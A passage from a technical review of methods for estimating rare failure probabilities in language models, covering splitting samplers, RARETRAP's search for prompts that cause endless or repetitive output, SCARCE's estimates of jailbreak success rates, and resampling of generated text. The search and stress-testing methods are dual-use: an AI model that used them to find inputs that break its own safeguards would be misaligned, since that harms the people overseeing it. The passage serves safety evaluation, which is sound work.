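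Other diagnostics are consistent with this. Acceptance rates stayed near 57 percent, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined closely, a particle's score became nearly independent of its earlier values after roughly 10 of the 900 moves at each level. The particles could still have missed separate regions, but if chance alone had decided which regions they entered, results would probably have varied more between repeated runs.

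The more likely cause is the prior. Splitting estimates the probability of failure under the distribution its moves preserve, which here is the Student-t formula rather than the distribution of activations that prompts produce. (The first surviving fraction is an exception, since the particles start from recorded activations.) If the formula gives too little probability to the region where a target wins, the estimate will be too low, even if the sampler works well and the estimate is precise.

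Parulekar and Liu compared priors on the two-layer model, using 12 targets per distribution, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On hexadecimal prompts, there were none with 3 degrees of freedom, one with the default 5, six with 10, and eleven with a Gaussian prior. The choice of prior made little difference on the two other distributions they tested.

They interpret this as evidence that heavy tails are essential. However, changing the degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution also changes its variance. With the scale fixed at 1, as in the published pseudocode, the four priors have variances of 3, 1.67, 1.25 and 1, whereas whitened activations have variance 1. The better results may therefore come partly from a prior that is too wide. They also tried a version in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, which reduced the severe underestimates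 on hexadecimal prompts from one of 12 targets (8 percent) to none. This is only weak evidence that the assumption of independent coordinates caused the problem.

GA-AMLS and QLD both assume some form of independence. In QLD, the assumption is built into the recombination and is hard to change. In GA-AMLS, it is part of the prior, which a user can replace with a better one without changing the rest of the algorithm.

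### Why the two studies disagree

Importance sampling beat QLD in 2024, but in 2026 QLD had a far lower average loss than either importance sampling method on the same benchmark. The choice of loss does not explain this reversal, although it does explain why QLD and GA-AMLS swap ranks. The Itakura–Saito loss favors methods that overestimate, which should have helped QLD in 2024, and Wu and Hilton found the same ranking with the squared log error.

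The main difference is that Wu and Hilton calibrated the estimates before computing the loss, because an estimate of zero would have made the loss infinite. They replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c separately for each method and setting to minimize the loss against the reference probabilities. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the constants for each target using only the other targets, so that a target's reference probability didn't affect its own calibration.

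This step almost eliminates the penalty for estimating zero. Suppose a method returns zero for every target between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, and these targets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. If the fit replaces the zeros with the targets' average true probability, about 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, the mean Itakura–Saito loss on these targets is 0.21, about the same as for an estimate that is double the true probability. In Parulekar and Liu's evaluation with α = 2, each of the same zeros receives a penalty between 3,000 and 30,000.

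Calibration also corrects constant bias. If QLD's estimates were exactly 1,000 times too high on every target, setting a to 1/1,000 would make them perfect. The error left after calibration depends mostly on how consistently the estimates rise and fall with the true probability. Importance sampling did better by this measure, probably because its nonzero estimates come from prompts that cause the failure.

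Wu and Hilton's evaluation measures how informative an estimate is to someone who already knows the method's typical errors, while Parulekar and Liu's measures how good the estimate is by itself. The second is closer to real use, because a real user has no reference probabilities for rare events and so cannot fit a correction. Calibration still has some value, since a method with a stable bias may be easier to improve than one with scattered errors. By that standard, QLD's smaller spread would favor it over GA-AMLS.

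The new loss is also partly arbitrary, because ε determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹, 330 when it is 10⁻⁷ and 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. A few zeros on the more common targets can therefore dominate the average loss for ITGIS or MHIS. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and report that these two methods' losses fell steeply as it grew. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models at every ε they tried.

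The constant also makes the loss less symmetric for very rare targets. At p = 10⁻⁹, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of about 26, while one 1,000 times too high still has a loss of 59. This favors GA-AMLS over QLD on the rarest targets. But it can't fully explain the result, because GA-AMLS also beat QLD on all three models with the squared log error, which has no such constant.

A software error also contributed. Parulekar and Liu found that the public QLD code wrongly rejected some valid solutions when searching for the shortest vector that produces the target. They fixed the error, which improved QLD's results over those in the 2024 paper.

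### How reliable the reference values are

At p = 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain about four failures on average, so the reference probability has a standard error of 48 percent. The standard error falls to 15 percent at 10⁻⁸ and about 5 percent at 10⁻⁷. An error of 48 percent is small compared with the estimators' errors, which often exceed a factor of ten, but it matters for close comparisons. Nearly a quarter of the targets for the one-layer model had fewer than 20 failures in the reference run.

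Selecting targets by their reference values also introduces a slight bias. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7 percent chance of appearing at least five times, which is enough to enter the benchmark with a reference above 10⁻⁹. Its reference is then at least twice its true probability, so a perfect estimate would look too low. This bias hurts GA-AMLS and favors methods that overestimate.

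Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the targets that had fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 reference failures. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, and the results for the two-layer model changed most. GA-AMLS still had the lower loss on all three models for targets with between 50 and 200 failures. For targets with at least 2,000 failures (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD had the lower loss on the two larger models, at 15 against 89 and 10 against 31. The advantage of GA-AMLS is therefore concentrated on rare targets, although the noisiest reference values don't explain all of it.

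### What the splitting method costs

The methods in this comparison used different amounts of computation. On the two-layer model, one GA-AMLS estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. GA-AMLS used roughly 40 times as many floating-point operations as MHIS. Each evaluation involves only the last step of the model, but reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes at least 23 levels of 1.8 million proposals each.

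If the compute recorded for ITGIS corresponds to about 65,536 forward passes, one GA-AMLS estimate on this model used as much arithmetic as 7 or 8 million direct samples. That many samples would measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 12 percent. The same samples would also give estimates for every target token, whereas GA-AMLS needs a new run for each. Running GA-AMLS on all 256 targets of one distribution would take a little under half the arithmetic of the 4.3-billion-sample reference run. The method can save computation when a user wants the probabilities of a few very rare targets, but not when they want those of hundreds of tokens.

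All the results come from models with at most four layers and from single-token events on independent random tokens. We don't know how the method behaves on larger models, including whether a 512-coordinate Student-t prior would still be adequate for the activations of a modern model.

### Why the benchmark does not isolate discreteness

The benchmark cannot show whether discreteness explains why searching over tokens fails while searching over activations works. Parulekar and Liu describe discrete search as brittle and say this makes it difficult to apply Webb and colleagues' splitting method directly to language models, but neither study ran splitting on tokens.

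MHIS, the nearest comparison, also differs from GA-AMLS in drawing from a single tilted distribution instead of working through a series of levels. It scores samples by the target's logit, while GA-AMLS uses the target's margin over the largest other logit. It used about a fortieth as much computation. MHIS estimates the probability of failure over real prompts, while GA-AMLS estimates it under a fitted prior. The particles in GA-AMLS may end at activations that no token sequence produces, so a nonzero estimate does not prove that a failing prompt exists. A zero estimate from MHIS means only that its walk found no failing prompt.

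ARC says splitting "could be adapted to our setting" but would still have to find failing prompts. It also acknowledges that stronger samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. One candidate is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which builds samples step by step and uses estimates of future success to decide which to keep. The zeros in the benchmark are therefore evidence only about two fairly simple token-based methods with a small budget.

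The budget of 65,536 forward passes would alone make it hard to test splitting on tokens fairly. With 1,000 particles and nine levels that each keep a tenth of them, it allows only about seven moves per particle at each level, too few to replace every token in even a ten-token prompt. The amount of computation that GA-AMLS used on the two-layer model would allow about 800 moves.

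## Estimates made in continuous substitutes for larger models

Researchers rarely have reference probabilities for large models, because running billions of prompts directly would take too much computation. Two methods from 2026 estimate failure probabilities for such models by applying splitting to vectors of real numbers. RARETRAP turns every vector into a prompt and runs the model on it, so it avoids a problem with Parulekar and Liu's activations, which may not correspond to any text. SCARCE replaces the hand-made score with one learned from labeled examples.

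### From a random vector to a scored answer

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, uses a target model and a surrogate model. The target is the model under test. The surrogate is used only for its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the items in its vocabulary. The surrogate can be the target itself or a much smaller model.

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard Gaussian numbers.
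2. For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, compute a point in the surrogate's embedding space:

   e_i = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_i z

Here μ is the mean of the token embeddings and C is their covariance matrix. R_i rotates z differently for each position i, and Q places the result in the larger embedding space. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token.
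4. Decode the 40 tokens to text and send it to the target, which applies its own tokenizer.
5. Generate the target's answer with argmax decoding and compute a score from it.

One score is the length of the answer, and an answer fails if it reaches 20,000 tokens. The other score measures repetition. Let D_n be the number of distinct runs of n consecutive tokens in the answer, divided by the total number of such runs. The score is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, and an answer fails if it scores 0.99 or more. For example, an answer in which all three ratios are 0.2 scores 0.992 and fails.

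Each move changes z instead of the tokens. It adds a small uniform random number to every coordinate, applies a Metropolis–Hastings test to each coordinate separately, and rejects the whole new vector if the resulting answer scores below the level. The base distribution of z is always Gaussian, so the algorithm does not require the probability of a token sequence.

### Cells on which the score is constant

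The search space is continuous, but the score is not a continuous function on it. At each position, the program compares the squared distances from a point to all the tokens. These distances share a quadratic term in z, which cancels, so comparing two tokens gives a linear inequality. The vectors that produce a particular token at one position therefore form a convex polyhedron, and those that produce a particular sequence form a cell, which is the intersection of 40 polyhedra. Eshra and colleagues prove that these cells divide up the whole latent space and that a sequence's probability is the Gaussian probability of its cell.

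All points in a cell give the same prompt and, under argmax decoding, the same answer and score. A small move either stays in the cell and leaves the prompt unchanged, or crosses a boundary and replaces at least one token. As the steps shrink, the acceptance rate approaches one, as it does for a continuous score, but only because most moves leave the prompt unchanged.

The latent space has some advantages over editing tokens directly. The user can adjust how many tokens a typical move replaces by changing the step size, since a larger step crosses more boundaries. Several positions can change together, which allows a move from AB to BA. New tokens tend to have embeddings close to those of the tokens they replace, although this helps only if the target responds similarly to both.

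Mixing is probably weak at the published settings. Each level starts from 100 survivors and makes nine moves from each, with a step size that the program adjusts toward a 30 percent acceptance rate. Even at the largest step size allowed, a rough calculation that ignores the level's threshold gives a correlation of about 0.7 between a coordinate's first and last values. Many of the 1,000 particles at a level are therefore similar to others that came from the same survivor.

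A score that is constant on cells also produces ties. RARETRAP multiplies its estimate by 0.1 for every completed level, even if ties let far more than a tenth of the particles survive. In one test, Eshra and colleagues shortened z to 100 numbers and used Qwen3-14B as both target and surrogate. The first two levels were both 275 tokens, which can happen only if about nine tenths of the particles at that stage had answers of exactly 275 tokens. The conditional probability of the second level was therefore 1, but RARETRAP still multiplies by 0.1, which would make the estimate ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues report no probability for this run and acknowledge that their implementation does not correct for ties.

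*An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, by Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, discusses a similar difficulty in engineering networks, whose components may have only two states, working or failed. Standard subset simulation has trouble with these networks because it fixes both the conditional probability and the number of samples at each level.

### The probabilities that RARETRAP estimated

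Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviors, using two surrogates for each model. The table shows some of the results.

| Target | Surrogate | At least 20,000 tokens | Repetition of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Itself | 0.545 | 0.575 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-14B | Itself | 0.0033 | 0.00041 |
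| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0039 | 0.0061 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0013 | 0.057 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0067 | 0.0061 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.086 | 0.00088 |

They also tested two proprietary models for long answers, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens with an estimated probability of 0.013, and in nearly all of these cases hidden reasoning used the whole budget before any visible text appeared. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Both models sampled their answers at random, so these probabilities are over both random prompts and completions.

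None of these events is very rare. In 16 of the 40 open-weight cases, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts failed, so the program reported the direct estimate without using splitting. Another 13 cases needed only one level above the initial population, for a total of 1,900 evaluations each. At a probability of 0.018, that budget gives an error of about 17 percent with direct sampling and 12 percent with splitting and ideal moves. Since the actual moves are far from ideal, splitting may have been no more accurate than direct sampling in these cases.

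The advantage over direct sampling is larger for the rarest open-weight event, which has an estimated probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and with ideal moves its relative error would be about 17 percent. Direct sampling would need about 86,000 evaluations to match that error.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, with five splitting runs in each. In every case, the average of the runs was within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling, as were most of the individual runs. This is good evidence against a gross error in the method, but only for probabilities that direct sampling can estimate, and Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to that range.

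Their results at higher thresholds suggest that individual estimates are less precise than the ideal formula implies. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they estimate that Qwen3-14B reaches 20,000 tokens with probability 0.0039 and 32,768 tokens with probability 0.0076. Every answer that reaches 32,768 tokens also reaches 20,000, so the second probability cannot be larger if both runs use the same base distribution. With ideal moves, each estimate would have an error of about 14 percent, and a ratio of 1.9 between them would be very unlikely. Either the real errors are much larger, or the program drew new random matrices for the second run, which changed the base distribution.

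In the run for 32,768 tokens, the length thresholds were 323, 607 and 32,768. Eshra and colleagues conclude that an answer that fails to stop tends to continue until it reaches whatever limit they set. Splitting worked because answers a few hundred tokens longer than usual came from prompts that were more likely to produce endless answers, even though few answers had lengths in between.

### Learning the score from labeled examples

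*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where a user may not know which number to use as a score. The method needs an encoder, which converts each input to a vector, and a set of inputs labeled as failures or normal cases. It scores a new vector by its position relative to the two groups.

The simplest score is how far the new vector lies along the line from the average normal vector to the average failure vector. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the center of the failure vectors, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. A third, PC1, is the position along the direction in which the vectors vary most. The usual splitting procedure then sets its levels on the chosen score.

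Using a learned score gives an estimate of the probability that an input's score reaches the final level. This equals the failure probability only if the inputs that reach that level are the same ones that cause failure. Wang and colleagues therefore use labeled data to correct the result for language models.

### What the supermartingale bound guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimate at every level. Let P̂_k be the estimated probability of reaching level k and P_k the true one, given the levels that the run chose. Their proof shows that the ratio P̂_k/P_k is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

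P̂_k ≤ P_k/δ at all levels k

The user can therefore stop at any level and still apply the bound.

The proof assumes that the expected estimate of each conditional probability, given the information from the previous level, is no larger than the true one. At the intermediate levels the estimate is always 0.1, so the true probability of passing the chosen threshold must be at least 0.1. But the program sets the threshold from a random sample, and with a continuous score the true probability is below 0.1 in about half of all runs. The shortfall is small for large samples, about 2 percent with 20,000 particles. With ideal moves the proof can be repaired, because setting the level at the best discarded score makes the ratio correct on average over the samples.

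The bound follows from averages alone, so it doesn't depend on continuity. Ties make its assumption easier to satisfy, because more than a tenth of the inputs may then pass a level that enters the formula as 0.1.

However, the bound is weak and limits only overestimates, while underestimates are usually the greater danger for safety. At δ = 0.05, it allows an estimate 20 times too high. Rearranged, the inequality is P_k ≥ δP̂_k, so an estimate of 10⁻⁴ implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues describe the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but the inequality sets no upper limit on the true probability, and an estimate of zero always satisfies it.

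### SCARCE on images

Wang and colleagues estimated reference failure probabilities for 100 MNIST test images from a million random perturbations of each image. The average was 0.403 percent. The five best learned scores gave averages between 0.402 and 0.403 percent, while a conventional splitting program gave 0.964 percent. The program's mean absolute error was about 400 to 500 times larger than those of the five learned scores.

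This agreement is impressive, but the events are not rare, and SCARCE used between 660,000 and 715,000 evaluations per image, about two thirds as many as the reference. Direct sampling with that many draws would estimate a probability of 0.4 percent with a relative error of about 2 percent.

Webb and colleagues' splitting estimates used a simple difference of logits as the score and agreed closely with direct sampling on the same dataset, so the conventional program's poor result doesn't show that hand-made scores fail in general. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to intermediate thresholds that were too loose.

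### SCARCE on language-model conversations

For language models, Wang and colleagues used 40,320 records of conversations with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some with automated attempts to get unsafe answers and others with harmless requests. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers, and its internal activations were reduced to 64 numbers per answer. A splitting run took about 0.3 seconds, far too little time to generate new conversations, so the estimates are based on the recorded ones.

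Wang and colleagues approximate the rate of unsafe answers in a population where a fraction η of users are attackers as η times the success rate of the attacks, which was between 5 and 25 percent. At η = 0.001, the result is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The event is rare mainly because of η, which the user of the method chooses. The success rate is high enough to measure by counting.

With the PC1 score, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average. The bootstrap intervals for the reference values, which show how much those values would vary across different samples of conversations, had an average relative half-width of 27.9 percent. If these are 95 percent intervals, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from its reference value by about 11 percent. The much smaller observed difference suggests that the estimates and reference values share most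 of their sampling error. Wang and colleagues say only that the estimates agree with the reference values within the uncertainty of those values.

The correction step can explain the close agreement. The program estimates the probability that the score exceeds a threshold and multiplies it by precision/recall. Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that are above the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labeled answers are failures and 80 of the 1,000 are above the threshold, including 60 failures. Precision is 60/80, recall is 60/100, and precision/recall is 100/80. Multiplying this by the 8 percent of answers above the threshold gives exactly 10 percent, the failure rate in the labeled data.

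The number 60 cancels, so the correction is always the labeled failure rate divided by the share of labeled answers above the threshold. If the labels and the reference come from the same collection, as they appear to here, the comparison mainly tests whether splitting correctly measured the share of answers above the threshold. It gives little evidence about whether SCARCE could predict an unknown failure rate.

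A test on a second style of attack supports this reading. When Wang and colleagues reused the correction from the first style, the estimate was about 42 percent too low. When they recomputed the correction from labeled examples of the second style, the error fell to 2.9 percent. The score and its threshold transferred, but the correction had to come from data that already contained the quantity being estimated.

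Learned scores also transferred poorly from images to language models. The score with the lowest error on MNIST had an average error of about 4,000 percent on the conversations, compared with 57 percent for the Mahalanobis score. With the Mahalanobis score, the estimates were still about 0.7 times the reference after the number of particles was raised from 20,000 to 500,000. Most of the 64 numbers contained little but noise, which the Mahalanobis distance amplified.

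Small errors in the score matter more as η falls. At η = 0.001 there are 999 ordinary users for each attacker. If an ordinary user's answer exceeds the threshold only a thousandth as often as an attacker's, the estimate is about twice as high as it should be. Wang and colleagues propose a measure for choosing a score when no reference is available, based on how rarely normal cases look like failures. It ranked six families of scores in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.83), but six are too few to show that it works in general.

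### The distribution that a substitute induces

Even a perfectly accurate estimate made in a continuous substitute may be an estimate of the wrong probability. Let π(x) be the probability of text x under the base distribution of interest, and q(x) its probability under the distribution that the substitute induces. Splitting on the substitute estimates the sum of q(x) over all failing texts, but the wanted probability is the sum of π(x) over those texts. The two sums are guaranteed to be equal only if q matches π. Otherwise, they are equal only if the differences between q(x) and π(x) happen to cancel over the failing texts.

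Even when q closely matches π overall, it can give a very different probability for a rare event. Suppose the failure probability p under π is 10⁻⁶, and turning π into q requires moving 0.1 percent of the probability from some texts to others. The failure probability under q could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.001. A useful guarantee has to be about ratios. If q(x) is always within a factor of 2 of π(x), the two failure probabilities are also within a factor of 2 of each other.

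*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that ordinary differences in how users word a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An input distribution with the right topics but slightly unusual wording could therefore give a very different estimate.

In principle, a user could correct for the mismatch by weighting each failing prompt by π(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling. With RARETRAP, q(x) is hard to calculate because it is the Gaussian probability of a cell in 200 dimensions. Some token sequences may also have no cell, in which case q would never produce them and weighting could not account for any failures among them.

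RARETRAP's induced distribution is far from ordinary text. Eshra and colleagues describe its prompts as short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. A safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The projection may be part of the reason the prompts are so unusual. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the projected points' average squared distance from the mean embedding is only about 5 percent of the tokens' average. This favors tokens near the mean, which may include many that the surrogate rarely saw in training.

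The choice of map can change the results substantially. Eshra and colleagues applied two different projections to the same 100 random vectors, using Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as both target and surrogate. With the projection described above, the median answer reached the 20,003-token limit. With a projection that ignores the shape of the embeddings, the median was 592 tokens. The model and the definition of failure were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the distribution of prompts.

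### Reference measures and deployment rates

Eshra and colleagues accept this argument. They write that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". They argue that a fixed surrogate gives every model the same test, and that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every surrogate distribution.

This is a reasonable defense of comparing models under one stated distribution, but the comparisons may not hold under another. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B have almost the same probability of severe repetition, 0.057 and 0.050. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's probability is seven times Qwen3.8-27B's. A developer could still use a fixed distribution to check whether a change to a model reduces failures under that distribution. The result would not show whether ordinary users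 benefit, because the developer might just train the model to reject unreadable prompts.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead started from the target distribution. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next answer, and used these answers to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases of GPT-5-series models, the predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates after release.

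Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers and observed in 35.2. They separated the effect of using older conversations from that of differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Matching the distribution therefore requires matching the system around the model as well as the prompts, because the model's answers depend on both.

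This approach counts events directly, so it loses precision when they are rare. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000 answers. Splitting could in principle reach lower probabilities, but moves that edit real conversations must leave the distribution of those conversations unchanged, and nobody has a formula for that distribution.

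## Experiments that resample text while it is being generated

A language model's answers to a fixed prompt are easier to resample than real conversations because the model can continue any unfinished answer with exactly the right probabilities. An algorithm can therefore cut or copy answers instead of editing them token by token.

Repeated sampling can reveal failures that don't appear in a single answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B. With argmax decoding, the model answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

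### New endings instead of small edits

Cutting an answer at some point and letting the model write a new ending avoids the rejections usually caused by replacing a token in the middle. The position of the cut works as a rough step size, ranging from a few changed tokens for a late cut to nearly all of them for an early one.

Dorman and colleagues use this move in transition path sampling, a method that physicists and chemists developed for simulated trajectories.

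1. Pick a cut position c at random from 1 to L, where L is the number of tokens in the current completion x.
2. Keep the first c tokens and let the model write a new ending. This gives a completion x′ with L′ tokens.
3. Accept x′ or keep x, using the Metropolis–Hastings test.

The target is a tilted distribution, p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λφ(x)), where φ is the quantity of interest, such as how hard a text is to read. A negative λ makes high values of φ more common.

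Write a for the tokens before the cut, y for the old ending and y′ for the new one. The two completions share a, so the ratio of their target probabilities is

[p(y′ | a) / p(y | a)] × exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))

The algorithm proposes the new completion with probability (1/L) × p(y′ | a), and it would propose the reverse change with probability (1/L′) × p(y | a). Multiplying the target ratio by the reverse probability and dividing by the forward one cancels both endings, which leaves the acceptance ratio

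exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x))) × L/L′

A longer completion has more places to cut, so the algorithm picks each of them less often, and the factor L/L′ corrects for this. Without it, the chain would produce twice as many 100-token completions, relative to 50-token ones, as it should. The ratio doesn't contain the model's probabilities, so the method also works on a model that returns only text.

A splitting algorithm could use the same move. With λ = 0, it would accept a new completion above the level with probability min(1, L/L′) and reject every completion below it.

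In Dorman and colleagues' pseudocode, the earliest cut comes after the first token, so a chain can never change the first token of its completion. This hardly matters in their main experiment, where the prompt stops in the middle of the word "rhinoceros" and the first token almost always completes the word. But in a chat model, the first token may determine whether the answer is a refusal. Chains that start with different first tokens would stay in separate groups, like the prompts starting with AB and BA. Allowing a cut before the first token solves this.

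### Children's stories that are hard to read

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Every completion had 100 tokens, so the length factor was always 1. They studied two quantities, the log-probability of a completion and its automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

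An index of 1 corresponds to readers aged five or six, and 14 to a university student.

For each quantity they used ten positive and ten negative values of λ. The chains started at weak tilts and moved to stronger ones, taking 40,000 steps at each. They report 400,000 samples per tilt, which implies ten chains. A step regenerates 50 tokens on average, so the eight million steps over the twenty tilts generated about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. For comparison, they also drew 4.2 million direct samples, which took about the same number of tokens.

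To recover probabilities under the untilted model, they pooled the samples from all the tilts with 200,000 direct samples. If tilt j supplied a share α_j of the pool, a completion gets a weight proportional to

1 / Σ α_j exp(−λ_j φ) / Z_j

where Z_j is the average of exp(−λ_j φ) under the untilted model. The program doesn't know these averages, so it solves for all of them together. This is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio method, and it requires the samples from neighboring tilts to overlap.

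The resulting histograms included values orders of magnitude less likely than direct sampling could reach, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling. But direct sampling could not check the rarest values. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with the first half of each, some of the tail estimates differed by nearly 100 percent, and they conclude only that the estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The method is also biased for chains of finite length, unlike splitting with fixed levels.

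Their convergence test is rather lenient. They discarded the first tenth of each run and then removed every tilt with a Gelman–Rubin statistic of 1.1 or more. In their formula, this statistic is about 1 plus the ratio of the variance of the chains' averages to the variance within a chain. If a chain is equivalent to n independent samples, this ratio is 1/n, so a value of 1.1 corresponds to about ten independent samples from a chain of 36,000 steps. The test removes the worst runs, but it can miss chains that are all stuck in similar text.

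Under strong tilts toward high readability scores, chains often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model assigns such text a fairly high probability once the repetition has begun, and the text's score is so extreme that almost any new ending would lower it. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15, partly because readability scores have little meaning above 14, and found that this improved the sampling. All completions above the cap are tied, so the chain can move freely among them, but the tilt no longer pushes it toward more extreme text.

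Early tokens are also hard to change. Changing any of the first five tokens of a 100-token completion requires one of the first four cuts, which the algorithm picks 4 percent of the time. Cutting that early produces what is practically a new sample. If only one new sample in a million is as extreme as the current completion, the chain accepts such a change about once in 25 million steps. The mix of openings therefore has to be right before the tilt becomes strong. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, or letting chains at different tilts exchange completions.

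They also warn that tilting does not work on a yes-or-no property, because it has no intermediate values through which to shift the distribution gradually. For these properties they call for proxies that vary smoothly, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text or a reward model's score. The proxy only guides the sampling, and the original property still defines the event.

### Copying unfinished answers

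The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues keeps N unfinished answers, each with a weight, instead of editing finished ones. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced the weighted ensemble method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

1. Start with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer to the next checkpoint, for example by a fixed number of tokens.
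3. Sort the answers into bins according to a measure of progress, called the reaction coordinate.
4. Divide the N places about equally among the occupied bins. In a bin with total weight W and n places, draw n answers with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give each copy the weight W/n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, but don't resample after the last extension. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

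Suppose 98 of 100 answers are in an ordinary bin and 2 are in a promising one. After resampling, each bin has 50 answers, weighing 0.0196 each in the ordinary bin and 0.0004 each in the promising one. Some ordinary answers remain and can still fail later, whereas splitting would have discarded all of them.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, even random ones, provided every occupied bin gets at least one place. As in splitting with fixed levels, this is because an answer's copies together carry, on average, the weight the answer had before resampling.

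The variance does depend on the bins. Let ψ(a) be the probability that an answer beginning with the text a eventually fails. For each bin at each checkpoint, let π be the probability that the model's answers fall into the bin, and α the share of the N places that the bin receives. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N, the variance of the estimate multiplied by N approaches

Σ (π²/α) U + Σ (π²/α) V

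where U measures how much ψ changes at random while the model writes from one checkpoint to the next, and V measures how much ψ differs among the answers in the same bin. The first sum, over U, covers the writing, including the first stretch. The second, over V, covers the random choice of which answers to copy, and it would be zero if all the answers in each bin had the same chance of failing.

If every bin received places in proportion to its probability, π²/α would equal π. The first sum would then be p(1 − p), the value for direct sampling, and copying could only make the estimate worse. The gain has to come from giving extra places to bins where the outcome is most uncertain. If one of two bins has a probability of 1 percent and receives half the places, its π²/α falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, while that of the other bin rises from 0.99 to 1.96. This greatly reduces the first sum if nearly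 all the uncertainty is in the small bin, but almost doubles it if the bins carry no information.

The best reaction coordinate would be ψ itself, which is unknown. Liu and colleagues point out that a toxicity score only measures how toxic a text already is, and the first few tokens of a story rarely show how it will end. They therefore group early answers by the model's hidden states, which may contain information about what the model will write later, and switch to the score at a later checkpoint.

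### Learning where the text is going

An exact ψ could also choose the tokens. Suppose an algorithm draws each token with probability

P(token | a) × ψ(a + token) / ψ(a)

instead of P(token | a). When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole answer, the intermediate values of ψ cancel. A failing answer x then has probability p(x)/p, where p is the overall failure probability, and an answer that doesn't fail has probability zero. Every sample would be a failure with an importance weight of exactly p, so a single sample would give the right answer. But this requires knowing ψ for the empty text, which is p.

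Twisted sequential Monte Carlo replaces ψ with a learned approximation called a twist function. Like the weighted ensemble, it keeps many unfinished answers. It regularly copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. If the tokens come from the original model, each new token multiplies an answer's weight by the new twist value divided by the old one. When the answer is finished, the true outcome replaces the twist value. The tokens can also come from a distribution that the twist function tilts toward failure, but the weights then need a further correction.

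Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how to learn twists for language models when the event can be checked only on a finished text. Their method, contrastive twist learning, compares texts from the target distribution with texts that the current twist favors. *Foresight* (2026), which learns twists for other random processes, states that any positive twist gives an unbiased estimate, even if the twist is inaccurate. A poor twist does increase the variance.

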